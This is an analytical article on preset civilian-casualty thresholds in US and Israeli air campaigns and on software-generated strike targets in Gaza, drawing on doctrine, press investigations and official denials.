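# Preset civilian-casualty limits and the mass approval of machine-generated strike targets

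## How strikes are approved and what a casualty threshold does

A casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths that an officer may accept in a single strike without asking a superior. Someone higher up sets the number in advance, for a whole operation or for a kind of target. The US military calls its version the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, or NCV, and used it in the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

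Such limits drew much wider attention after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that their army had combined casualty thresholds with long lists of software-generated targets. They said that approving a target could then take seconds. The Israeli army rejects much of this account and describes the software as an aid to human analysts.

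A casualty threshold's effect depends on where it sits in the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. The most detailed public descriptions of this chain are American, but Israel has published only summaries of its own procedure.

### One planned strike

Suppose an analyst concludes that an enemy commander is using a house as a headquarters, and nominates it as a target. Under the system for US forces in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the nomination opens a target file, a set of linked web pages with the intelligence, planning details and legal notes on that target. Analysts fill in the file until it meets a set standard, and the house then goes on a list of candidates.

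The next step is the identity check, in which several people confirm that a listed person or place is a lawful target. Intelligence agencies may vet the target, which means reviewing whether it matches its description in the file. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies, and reserve it for cases where the risk of a mistake is high. A validation board then compares the target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may fire). Someone also has to establish "positive identification" from observation, for instance by sight or from electronic signals, and do so again shortly before the attack.

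Specialists called weaponeers work out which munition would destroy the target, and trained analysts estimate what else it would hit. If that includes a neighbour's home, they can try a smaller warhead, a delayed fuse so that the munition explodes underground, or a different aiming point. The analysts then estimate the harm again.

The US method for the estimate has five levels, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out (a later version has replaced it). At level one the analyst draws a boundary around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If no civilian object lies inside and the target raises no other special concern, the estimate is "low" and the work stops there. Otherwise the analyst goes up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon shrink the danger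 area. Only at level five does anybody count people, with a sum that amounts to this:

expected casualties = affected floor area (in thousands of square feet) × people per thousand square feet × casualty factor

The density figure comes from a table for the region, by type of building and time of day, unless the analyst has better current intelligence. The casualty factor is the share of the people present whom the strike is likely to kill or injure. It has only two values, 1 and 0.25, and the choice between them depends on such things as the weapon, its fuse and how close the building stands to the blast. Take an invented case: an apartment block with 12,000 square feet of floor space, half of it inside the danger area, and four people per thousand square feet at night. That makes 24 people. With a factor of 0.25 the estimate is 6 casualties, and with a factor of 1 it is 24. Under a threshold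 of 10, the lower estimate stays with the local commander and the higher one goes up the chain. (The American count includes the wounded, so it is broader than a count of expected deaths.)

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method is rough. It doesn't account for unpredictable passers-by and passing cars, weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions, and they warn analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count. A more troubling footnote in the same instruction attributes most incidents of collateral damage to misidentified targets. If analysts misidentify a man, the calculation counts him as the target, so his death adds nothing to the expected civilian harm, and a better density table would not catch the error.

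The file then goes to the approval authority, the rank or office entitled to order the strike, with a military lawyer to advise. In a planned US campaign, the commander often decides on many targets at once. Staff present a ranked list and a plan for attacking it, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the list. Commanders were therefore approving targets by list before the software described in the Gaza accounts existed.

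Aircrews or gunners plan and carry out the attack. During this phase the staff are supposed to confirm that the target is where the file says it is and that attacking it still serves the commander's purpose. Afterwards the commander responsible for the attacking forces and his staff assess whether the weapon hit, what it did and whether to attack again. A separate assessment covers the harm to civilians.

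This is the process for a deliberate strike. When a target appears suddenly, the same steps may have to happen much faster, and an observer on the ground or the aircrew may give the harm estimate aloud. The Joint Chiefs call that a "degraded mode" of estimation.

### The proportionality rule

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I*, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the legal test. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must take feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm. They must not launch any attack whose expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and must cancel it if that becomes apparent later.

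Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the 2015 US instruction states the same test in nearly the same words. Article 50 of the protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one.

The proportionality rule sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths. It prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, whereas a casualty threshold limits only the harm. Five expected civilian deaths might be acceptable in an attack on a rocket crew about to fire on a town and plainly excessive in an attack on an off-duty guard. Whether a strike falls above or below the threshold therefore does not determine whether it is lawful.

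The US instruction reduces the whole method to five questions, and the fifth puts two issues uncomfortably close together: whether the harm would be excessive for the advantage gained, and whether the decision has to go to the next level of command. The first requires a judgement about what this particular attack is worth, while an officer may need little more than the casualty estimate and the casualty threshold in the rules of engagement to settle the second.

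### Trigger, permission or cap

An army can use a casualty threshold to send difficult cases to more senior decision makers. Adams (2017), a US major who has written on targeting methods, defines the American value as the largest number of possible civilian casualties within a decision maker's authority for each strike, and says that a strike that would exceed it goes to the highest levels of government. Under the 2015 instruction, the defense secretary or the president decides, unless the rules of engagement delegate the decision. This process is deliberately slower. More senior people see the case, and the staff have a reason to look for a smaller bomb or a better hour to stay under the limit. Sarah Holewinski, the director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, told Defense Daily that without such a value there is no "forcing mechanism" to make the military discuss which civilian casualties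 it will accept.

The same number can also work as a standing permission. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* described the cutoff value as the number of civilian casualties an operation can cause without anyone having to ask senior leaders. Armies want this because asking takes time, and a target may be gone before the answer comes. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gave this reason when it reported that the Pentagon had handed more authority over such strikes to the general running the war.

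A casualty threshold requires an officer to refer a strike to a superior when the estimated number of civilian casualties exceeds a set limit, and lets the officer approve it otherwise. How much this restrains officers depends on the limit. If it is zero, any strike with an expected civilian casualty goes to a superior. If it is larger than the household of almost anyone on the target list, hardly any strike does, and the threshold mainly speeds up approval.

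A threshold's effect also depends on how officers handle strikes that fall below it. The Joint Chiefs write in their 2018 manual that no "mechanistic or numeric process" alone will settle whether to strike or to refer a case upward. If a strike is expected to kill three civilians and the threshold is five, an officer who follows the manual still has to ask whether the target justifies three deaths, while one who treats the threshold as the whole test approves the strike without asking. The record of an approval may not show whether the officer considered that question.

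The American cutoff value applies to each strike separately and does not cap total harm. A hundred strikes with four expected civilian deaths each would all fall below a threshold of five, but together they would be expected to kill four hundred civilians. An army could instead cap the total expected civilian deaths from its strikes in a given week or district, and stop or reconsider once it reached that number. People who hear of a "limit" on civilian casualties may well imagine this kind of cap.

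### When software supplies the nominations

In the sequence above, people limit the pace because each target file takes analysts' time, so an army can run out of finished files while it still has aircraft available. Yossi Sariel, a former commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, wrote a book about removing what he called the "human bottleneck" in identifying and validating targets. GRIP (2025), a Brussels peace-research institute, discusses the book alongside an Israeli military programme that sought to cut the time between detecting a target and destroying it to seconds.

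Three Israeli systems recur in the accounts from Gaza. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to bomb. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, Where's Daddy? tracks people whom Lavender has listed and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

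The army disputes the description of Lavender. In a statement carried by Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*, it denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts.

A scoring system also has a suspicion cut-off, which is easy to confuse with the casualty threshold. The software lists people who score above the cut-off as targets. Lowering the cut-off makes the list longer and, other things equal, puts more people on it by mistake. Raising the casualty threshold lets officers approve more of the list without asking a superior. An army can change the two numbers independently, and if it loosens both, more names reach the approving officer and fewer of them are referred to a superior.

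Software can also be used after a target has been nominated. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) describes four digital tools used by Israel, including ones that estimate how many civilians are in an area before an attack and notify soldiers when to attack. The longer *Questions and Answers* (2024), published with it, found that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, the Gospel's output reportedly includes a likely number of civilian casualties. If so, a specialist no longer has to work through the file to produce a harm estimate. The estimate also depends on timing, because if soldiers attack when a signal shows that a man has come home, his family is likely to be with him.

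People remain in the chain, at least formally. The IDF, the Israel Defense Forces, states that a trained intelligence analyst must identify every target, that an authorised officer must approve it, and that no technology may make the identification in their place. Recommendations that survive an analyst's vetting go into a "target bank", as an Israeli official explained in an interview that The Jerusalem Post reported. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whose view 

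Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets out an account in which the software's part is "very preliminary", and legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room". Media sources cited in the RUSI analysis describe a less thorough review, in which the analyst only confirms the target before it goes to a commander.

Both descriptions put a person at the same points in the chain, but they differ over how much work that person does, which an organisation chart doesn't show. Once nominations arrive faster than analysts can build files, the identity check becomes the slow step, and anyone who wants more strikes has a reason to shorten it. A casualty threshold also removes the pause to call a superior.

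The officer who approves a strike receives a name from the list and an estimate of how many civilians are likely to die. A superior has already ruled on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Under article 57, somebody must still verify that the man is a fighter and judge whether killing him justifies the deaths around him. If others have settled the list, the harm estimate and the limit beforehand, it is unclear what the approving officer has left to decide.

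## Casualty thresholds in US rules before AI target lists

American forces used casualty thresholds from the early 2000s until 2018, with target lists that analysts built by hand. This is the best-documented use of such limits, because the US military has released its 2015 instruction on estimating harm and one strike investigation that includes the limit in force, and several officers have described the practice under their own names.

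### A number to settle an argument

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, the crew of an armed Predator drone saw the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking out of his house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, the Air Force officer who headed the Predator cell, told Defense Daily that the general in charge tried to order a strike. A military lawyer at US Central Command in Florida refused to approve it, because four other people stood near Omar and nobody could prove they were not civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans lost track of him.

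Some months later, by Gersten's account, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and four people stood beside the target, a commander could tell the lawyers to stand down. Gersten thinks drones created the demand for this, because live video let people far from the fighting join a judgement that commanders used to make alone. If he is right, the threshold began as a way to get strikes approved, but he is a critic of the cutoff value and was recalling events from twenty years earlier.

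### How an estimate comes out "low" or "high"

The first four levels of the US method differ in how the analyst draws the danger area around the target. For levels one to three, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the edge of this area where a person standing in the open in a summer uniform would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Level two uses a general radius for guided weapons, and level three uses the radius for the particular warhead. Level four assumes that civilians are indoors, so the edge moves to where the blast would do almost no structural damage. At this level, the bomb must normally explode underground or inside the target building.

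If the estimate is "low" at any of these levels, nobody has to compare it with a casualty threshold. At level five the analyst estimates casualties separately for day, night and special occasions such as a religious holiday, then adds up the figures for all the affected buildings and rounds up. The strike is still "low", but only for the times of day or occasions whose total is no higher than the cutoff value. If every total is higher, the strike is "high" and normally goes to Washington.

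The invented apartment block from the previous section has 24 expected casualties at night. If the daytime figure is 6, an analyst using a cutoff of 10 marks the strike "low" and adds "day attack only". With a cutoff of 30, the strike is "low" at any hour. With a cutoff of zero, it is "high" and goes to Washington. The building and the bomb are the same in all three cases, so a "low" estimate can mean 24 casualties if the cutoff is high enough. Rounding up makes zero a strict cutoff, because even an estimate of 0.2 casualties becomes one.

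The defense secretary or the president normally sets the casualty threshold in the rules of engagement. If neither has given guidance, the regional commander may set one.

Much American firepower fell outside this procedure. The instruction requires no such estimate for helicopter rockets or for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, and it doesn't limit self-defence. Troops under fire who call for air support have no time for a formal estimate. Colonel Gary Crowder, deputy head of the command centre that ran the air wars over Iraq and Afghanistan, said in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that most civilian deaths happened in those situations. Human Rights Watch also found that US and NATO forces were far more likely to cause civilian casualties in unplanned strikes than in planned ones. Margulies writes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed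 Conflict* that some targeting teams relied too heavily on claims of self-defence and so avoided the slower process their superiors had imposed.

### Thirty in Iraq

Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, told Salon that the "magic number" was 30. If planners expected a strike to kill at least 30 civilians, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush had to sign off personally, but neither had to be told about strikes expected to kill fewer.

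Garlasco recalled that about 300 targets were over the limit in January 2003. He said the Air Force then changed bomb angles, fuses and bomb sizes and "got that number down to about 25". He seems to mean 25 targets rather than 25 deaths, though his wording is loose. If so, planners reworked more than nine in ten of the targets over the limit to meet it before anyone in Washington saw them.

It's harder to say how many lives that saved. Planners who only needed to avoid a signature could stop reducing the estimate at 29. The estimates were also poor. Garlasco told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures for Iraq. A drop in an estimate from 33 to 28 could easily be smaller than the error in the population data.

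Accounts differ on what happened to the strikes that stayed above the limit. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians* quotes a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who wrote that the Air Force general Michael Moseley reported after the invasion that commanders had asked for this clearance at least fifty times and had never been refused. Garlasco remembered two refusals, for the Al-Rasheed hotel and the Ministry of Information, both of which housed foreign journalists. Their totals also differ, but Garlasco may have been counting target files from before the war, and Moseley requests made during it. In both accounts, Washington approved all or nearly all of the requests.

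### One war, several limits

The number changed many times after 2003, and the reported values are hard to reconcile.

| Period | Place | Reported cutoff value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Iraq | 30 | Salon |
| From 2007 | Iraq, some targets | Up to 26 | Military Times |
| 2009 | Afghanistan | 1 | Adams |
| 2010 | Afghanistan | 9 | Military Times |
| After 2010 | Iraq | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
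| March 2015 | Hatra, Iraq | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| From late 2015 | Parts of Iraq and Syria | Up to 10 | Military Times |
| 2016 | Iraq | 5 | BuzzFeed News |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because a war rarely had a single limit. Gersten told Defense Daily that the limit depended on the target: 30 for Osama bin Laden, and typically zero for a low-level commander. It could also depend on who asked for the strike. A NATO spokesman told Salon that in Afghanistan in 2007, NATO forces would not carry out a planned strike if they had reason to think even one civilian was in the area. The separate American counterterrorism force there had looser rules, although American aircraft under the same command centre in Qatar flew almost all the strikes for both forces.

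Planners had no formula for the numbers. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that law and doctrine contain no table of how many civilian casualties a tank or a command post is worth. Planners weighed military aims against the anger that civilian deaths would cause locally, which helps explain the low values in Afghanistan, where the Americans needed the population's support.

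### From zero to ten against the Islamic State

When the United States began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) in 2014, the cutoff value for most targets was zero. This limit stopped some strikes. A retired officer told Military Times that commanders had located seven buildings in Raqqa that ISIS used as its headquarters, but had not bombed them because civilians were too close.

Delay accounted for much of this restraint. Adams, an Air Force lawyer who wanted looser rules, complained that approval from the top could take days when a crew had minutes. In his hypothetical example, a bomber crew has hit a weapons store and needs to strike it again, but a wounded ISIS fighter now lies beside it. US policy counted wounded fighters as noncombatants, so the expected casualties from a second strike exceed the limit. The crew knows that approval will not come in time, so it flies home.

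A limit of zero cannot guarantee that no civilians die, because officers compare it with the number of deaths they expect. In March 2015 a US strike on an ISIS checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child. BuzzFeed News quotes the limit from the military's own investigation, "NCV = 0", and treats the deaths as a violation of it. If officers had not noticed the civilians, or had taken them for fighters, their estimate would have been zero and the strike would have met the limit.

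The same weakness had far worse results in Mosul on 17 March 2017. An American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were there. According to Defense Daily, the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known.

By then the limits were looser. From late 2015 the Pentagon let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war, approve strikes that had previously needed Central Command's consent. Officials described a sliding scale to Military Times, with up to 10 civilian casualties allowed in several areas. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last for a matter of hours. (Defense Daily puts the relaxation of the rules at the end of 2016. Both reports can be right if zero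 remained the usual value outside those areas.)

An intelligence official relayed to BuzzFeed News a conversation in which a soldier was asked how a special operations drone team decided when too many civilians were present. The soldier replied that under 10 "we're good to take the shot". This is a single remark from an anonymous source, but it is what one would expect from someone who treats the new threshold as the whole test. A former senior military lawyer told the same outlet that, officially, the threshold determines who may approve an attack and leaves open whether to attack.

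Gersten, who by 2015 was a deputy commander in the campaign, had little difficulty asking for a higher limit. He told Defense Daily that when a strike looked likely to exceed the limit, he would phone MacFarland, until MacFarland told him to stop calling and go to Central Command. He then woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, to ask for a value of 15, and Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten presents this as trust in a trained commander's judgement of proportionality, and adds that discussions could last hours when there was time.

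One could also conclude that the call had become a formality. The approval rate alone can't show whether it had, for either Austin in 2015 or Rumsfeld in 2003. An officer who has to wake a four-star general will probably drop his weakest cases before calling, and those aren't recorded as refusals.

The American experience supports a fairly limited conclusion. A threshold restrains officers only if it is low and superiors either refuse some requests to exceed it or answer so slowly that officers expect to lose the target. Requests must also be few enough for someone senior to think about each one. Adams counted more than 23,000 ISIS targets and pointed out that the president could not stand by to rule on them. Faced with that many targets and a limit of zero, the Pentagon delegated the decisions and raised the limit in some places. Analysts had assembled that list without the kind of software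 that later produced names in Gaza, so a faster supply of targets would presumably increase the pressure to delegate decisions and raise limits.

### Why the Pentagon dropped the number

The Pentagon stopped using cutoff values in 2018 and left them out of the next version of its classified instruction on estimating harm. Few people outside the military noticed. Three years later a spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the department had not found the values "effective or useful". The department described its estimation process as rigorous. If that is right, a commander with a sound estimate and a good grasp of the law does not need a separate cutoff.

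Some of the officers who had worked with the number were glad it was dropped. Gersten thought it gave false precision to decisions that commanders make in seconds, with poor information. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, specifically criticized the limit of zero. He argued that it went far beyond what the law requires and that, by slowing the campaign, it gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. He also warned that fighters have a reason to surround themselves with civilians if they know this will protect them.

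Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, defended the cutoff value as a way to force a discussion of civilian casualties before the military enters a new theatre of war, though she said something similar might also work. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said air crews need such a check because they are so far from the people below them. He said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians, and that higher ones gave commanders more latitude.

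That latitude is also the main objection to a set number among those concerned with civilian protection. Once an army has announced that ten casualties are within an officer's authority, nine can start to look acceptable, whatever the target is worth. The drone team's rule of thumb suggests this happened. Some journalists and human rights groups went further and called the cutoff value a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects that charge because it fails the test of criminal intent in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. His argument concerns a commander's criminal guilt, so it does not answer the objection that a set number can encourage bad judgement.

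The Soufan Center, a security research group, reports that the US Joint Staff studied casualties in the ISIS war from 2015 to 2017 and found that delegating strike approval was not a major factor in their increase. This appears to count against the idea that tighter control from above would have saved many lives. But the finding concerns who approved strikes, while Woods was talking about how high the casualty limit was, and a campaign could change either one without changing the other.

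Garlasco, by then an adviser to the Dutch peace organization PAX, told Defense Daily that in more than twenty years of work on the subject he had never known the Pentagon to compare the deaths it predicted with the deaths that occurred. Without that check, he argued, nobody can know whether the predictions are accurate. He therefore saw little purpose in the cutoff value and preferred a broader programme of training, casualty tracking and investigation. But a commander judging proportionality needs the same estimate, so abolishing the cutoff would not make the decision better informed.

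The Pentagon answered that civilian deaths have too many causes for anyone to measure how well one estimating tool works. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit group CNA who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical, and needed because predicted and actual harm differed.

### What the paperwork leaves out

Anyone trying to check the estimates would run into gaps in the military's own records. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a study for Congress, drew on strike data and interviews with more than 80 officials, planners and aid workers. It found that strike records can be incomplete and that forces cannot always reconstruct what happened in an operation. The military is especially likely to miss civilian deaths in air campaigns, because an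 overhead camera shows a collapsed building but not the people under it. Outside sources reported 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017.

The rules are only partly public. The government normally classified the cutoff values, so most of the figures in the table come from leaks, anonymous officials or retired officers. The 2015 instruction describes how an analyst was supposed to reach an estimate and who had to see it, but not how long a colonel actually spent on a case with an estimate of 8 and a limit of 10.

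The officers' recollections also do not show how often the limit led someone to give up a strike. Moseley's count of requests and Gersten's memory of phone calls would both leave out a crew that turned back because it expected no answer in time, like the one in Adams's example.

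## What Israeli officers and orders say about Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's casualty thresholds in Gaza comes from three press investigations, and nearly all the insiders in them spoke anonymously.

The earliest investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Four months later, in the Lavender investigation, Abraham quoted six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with software-generated targets. In December 2024, The New York Times published a much larger inquiry, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Kingsley's team also reviewed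 dozens of military records and checked the orders described with officers who knew their contents.

Because of those orders, the Times has the firmest evidence on the thresholds. The officers who spoke to Abraham give more detail about the identity check.

### "Collateral Damage 5"

Five sources told +972 Magazine that an Israeli target file for a private home includes the number of civilians an attack is likely to kill, under the heading "collateral damage". The army then sets a general limit on that number. One source said that under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every target file with an estimate of five civilian deaths or fewer.

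The directive works as a filter on the harm estimates analysts have already entered. If a commander raises the level from five to ten, every file with an estimate of six to ten becomes available at once, without anyone having to learn anything new about the people in those houses.

A security official who had taken part in attacks during earlier operations said that officers then approved a strike on a house marked Collateral Damage 5 only if they knew that a senior Hamas commander lived there. Someone still had to judge the target's value as well as apply the casualty limit. The official believed that by late 2023 the army could mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank, but he was not involved in the current war.

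An officer whom Abraham calls A. served in a target operations room during the war. He said that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice, because officers had advance permission to kill up to 20 civilians alongside any Hamas soldier.

The IDF rejects this. It wrote to the Guardian in April 2024 that its procedures require it to assess military advantage and expected civilian harm individually for each target, and that it does not make these assessments by category. In a longer account of its targeting procedures, updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that they forbid strikes on a category basis.

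An army can, at least on paper, have a general directive and still assess each target individually. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software helped make mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The army has answered the question of whether officers weighed the value of each target by describing its rules rather than what the officers did.

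### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while fighting continued inside Israel, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Kingsley reports that Israeli protocols have four levels of risk. Level Zero allows no risk to civilians. Level One allows up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to 10 and Level Three up to 20. The order made Level Three the standard.

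In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk harming five civilians, and only rarely 10 or more. The order also widened the range of targets to include the lowest-ranking fighters, small ammunition stores, lookouts, and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Officers needed a senior commander's permission only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or a clinic, and commanders regularly gave it.

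A limit of 20 civilian casualties makes most members' homes possible targets when it applies to everyone in an armed group of tens of thousands, rather than only to a few dozen senior commanders.

The Times describes two strikes on the same man, Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the army phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before bombing it, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. The October order made such warning shots optional, and officers said they became rare. On 10 October 2023 a jet bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. The strike killed him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour. He was senior enough to be a target under the old rules too, but in 2023 the army took less care over the people around him.

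The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, and said that its methods remained lawful. It does not deny that the new rules were looser. A senior officer explained that Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was at stake and feared a further invasion from Lebanon.

Strikes expected to kill more than 20 people went to senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, for approval. Four officers told Kingsley's team that these superiors occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians to kill a Hamas leader. One of Abraham's sources put the authorised figure at about 300 for the attack on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in October 2023. Intelligence sources in a later +972 Magazine investigation, *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, also described "triple-digit" authorisations for senior commanders. None of these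 accounts gives the number of requests refused, so, as with the American requests to Rumsfeld, it's hard to tell how much referral limited such strikes.

### Fifteen, five or twenty

The investigations agree that the limit rose steeply, but their numbers don't line up.

| When | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2023 | 20 per strike | Kingsley |
| First week of the war | 15 for a junior suspect | Abraham |
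| After about a week | 5, later raised again | Abraham |
| From 5 November 2023 | 10 for low-ranked militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry | Kingsley |
| From late January 2024 | 10 for nearly all targets except the most senior commanders | Kingsley |

B., a senior officer, gave the figures of 15 and five. Another of Abraham's sources said the limit was up to 20 in the first weeks, and A. remembered 20 as the rule for most of his service. The Times does not report that the limit fell to five in October.

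The limit of 15 matches none of the four official levels. B. may have misremembered, or his unit may have had its own rule below the general maximum. According to the NZ Herald, Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, also gave a figure of about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, citing numerous soldiers. This makes a memory error less likely. The drop to five is easier to explain, since five corresponds to Level One and commanders could have temporarily lowered the ceiling set by the order of 7 October.

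B. said that in the stricter period a limit of five made it "really difficult for us to attack", because the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. The limit evidently stopped strikes when it was smaller than a household. He also said that in the first week officers attacked almost without considering civilian harm, as they often couldn't tell who was at home. If so, the exact limit may have mattered little that week.

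Sources give different limits for the past. The NZ Herald reported that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, put the acceptable ratio in 2014 at one civilian for a high-level militant. A source for +972 Magazine said that dozens of deaths were permitted for a senior figure in earlier operations. They may have had different ranks of target in mind. The sources all describe an increase, but any estimate of its size, such as fourfold or twentyfold, depends on the baseline chosen.

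The order of 5 November halved the civilian-casualty limit for strikes on low-ranked militants to 10. By late January, officers in nearly all cases needed special permission to exceed 10. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes at or below that number, which had been exceptional before the war.

### The cap that lasted two days

For a short time, Israel also limited the total harm its strikes could risk, which the American system did not do. At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October 2023, the high command ordered that strikes in Gaza could endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. At the maximum of 20 civilians per strike, 25 strikes would have reached this limit.

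Military officials told Kingsley's team that the order was a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US military academy at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read the figure as a quota they had to reach. The leadership removed the cap two days after the order, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

### Twenty seconds and a male voice

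Before the war, Israeli intelligence officers who wanted to kill someone at home went through what they called "incrimination". They cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior member of the armed wing, and found out where he lived and when he was there. This was manageable for a few dozen people. But when the army decided to attack junior fighters as well, it did not know who many of them were, because nobody had routinely tracked them, B. told Abraham.

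The Lavender software was supposed to find members of armed groups. By Abraham's account, its developers gave it data on known fighters, and it then looked for people with similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a suspicion rating from 1 to 100, and officers treated anyone above the cut-off as a member of an armed group.

At first, officers used Lavender's ratings only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers general approval to use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

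The 90 per cent figure may overstate Lavender's accuracy. It applies only to the cut-off in force when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower ratings, who presumably included more mistakes. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also a loose description, since Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as its armed wing, and only members of the armed wing can be targeted for their membership alone. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

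Several sources said that after the general approval, the only remaining identity check for junior suspects was confirming that the target was a man. Officers assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a female target meant the software had made an error. B. listened for a male voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each name, checked dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

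This check could detect a woman using a suspect's phone, but not the suspect's brother or son. B. said that men who had been handed someone else's phone made up most of Lavender's mistakes. The check would also have failed to clear a policeman whose pattern of calls resembled a fighter's, or a man who shared a fighter's name and nickname.

The 20 seconds B. described covered only the identity check. The figure became the best-known detail of the story, and people often mistake it for the time needed to approve a bombing. Permission to bomb also depended on locating the man and on the harm estimate, which software also produced. The figure comes from one officer describing his own routine, whereas several sources described the male-only check.

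The IDF told Abraham, as it usually says, that an analyst must independently verify each target. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed fighters eligible for attack. The IDF says that under its procedures, an analyst may not identify someone as a target merely because he is in the database.

The army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is difficult to reconcile with what one of its officers said earlier. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, introduced as Colonel Yoav, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, in footage that Abraham obtained. He did not call the system Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final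 decisions. But the system he described does predict which individuals are suspect, and he said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021.

The army's statements about the Gospel conflict less sharply. In November 2023 an army spokesman said the system allowed the use of automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", as +972 Magazine reported. The IDF now writes that such tools cannot select or generate targets on their own. Both statements may be true, since the second only rules out tools doing this on their own.

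### Different units, different checks

Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that Lavender was one of several databases listing the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants, which is closer to the army's description than to Abraham's. Both descriptions could be true if a scoring program supplied names to a database, but the published testimony doesn't establish that.

In one common method, software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to find out whether they had located a wanted man. Some units used software to transcribe and translate the calls.

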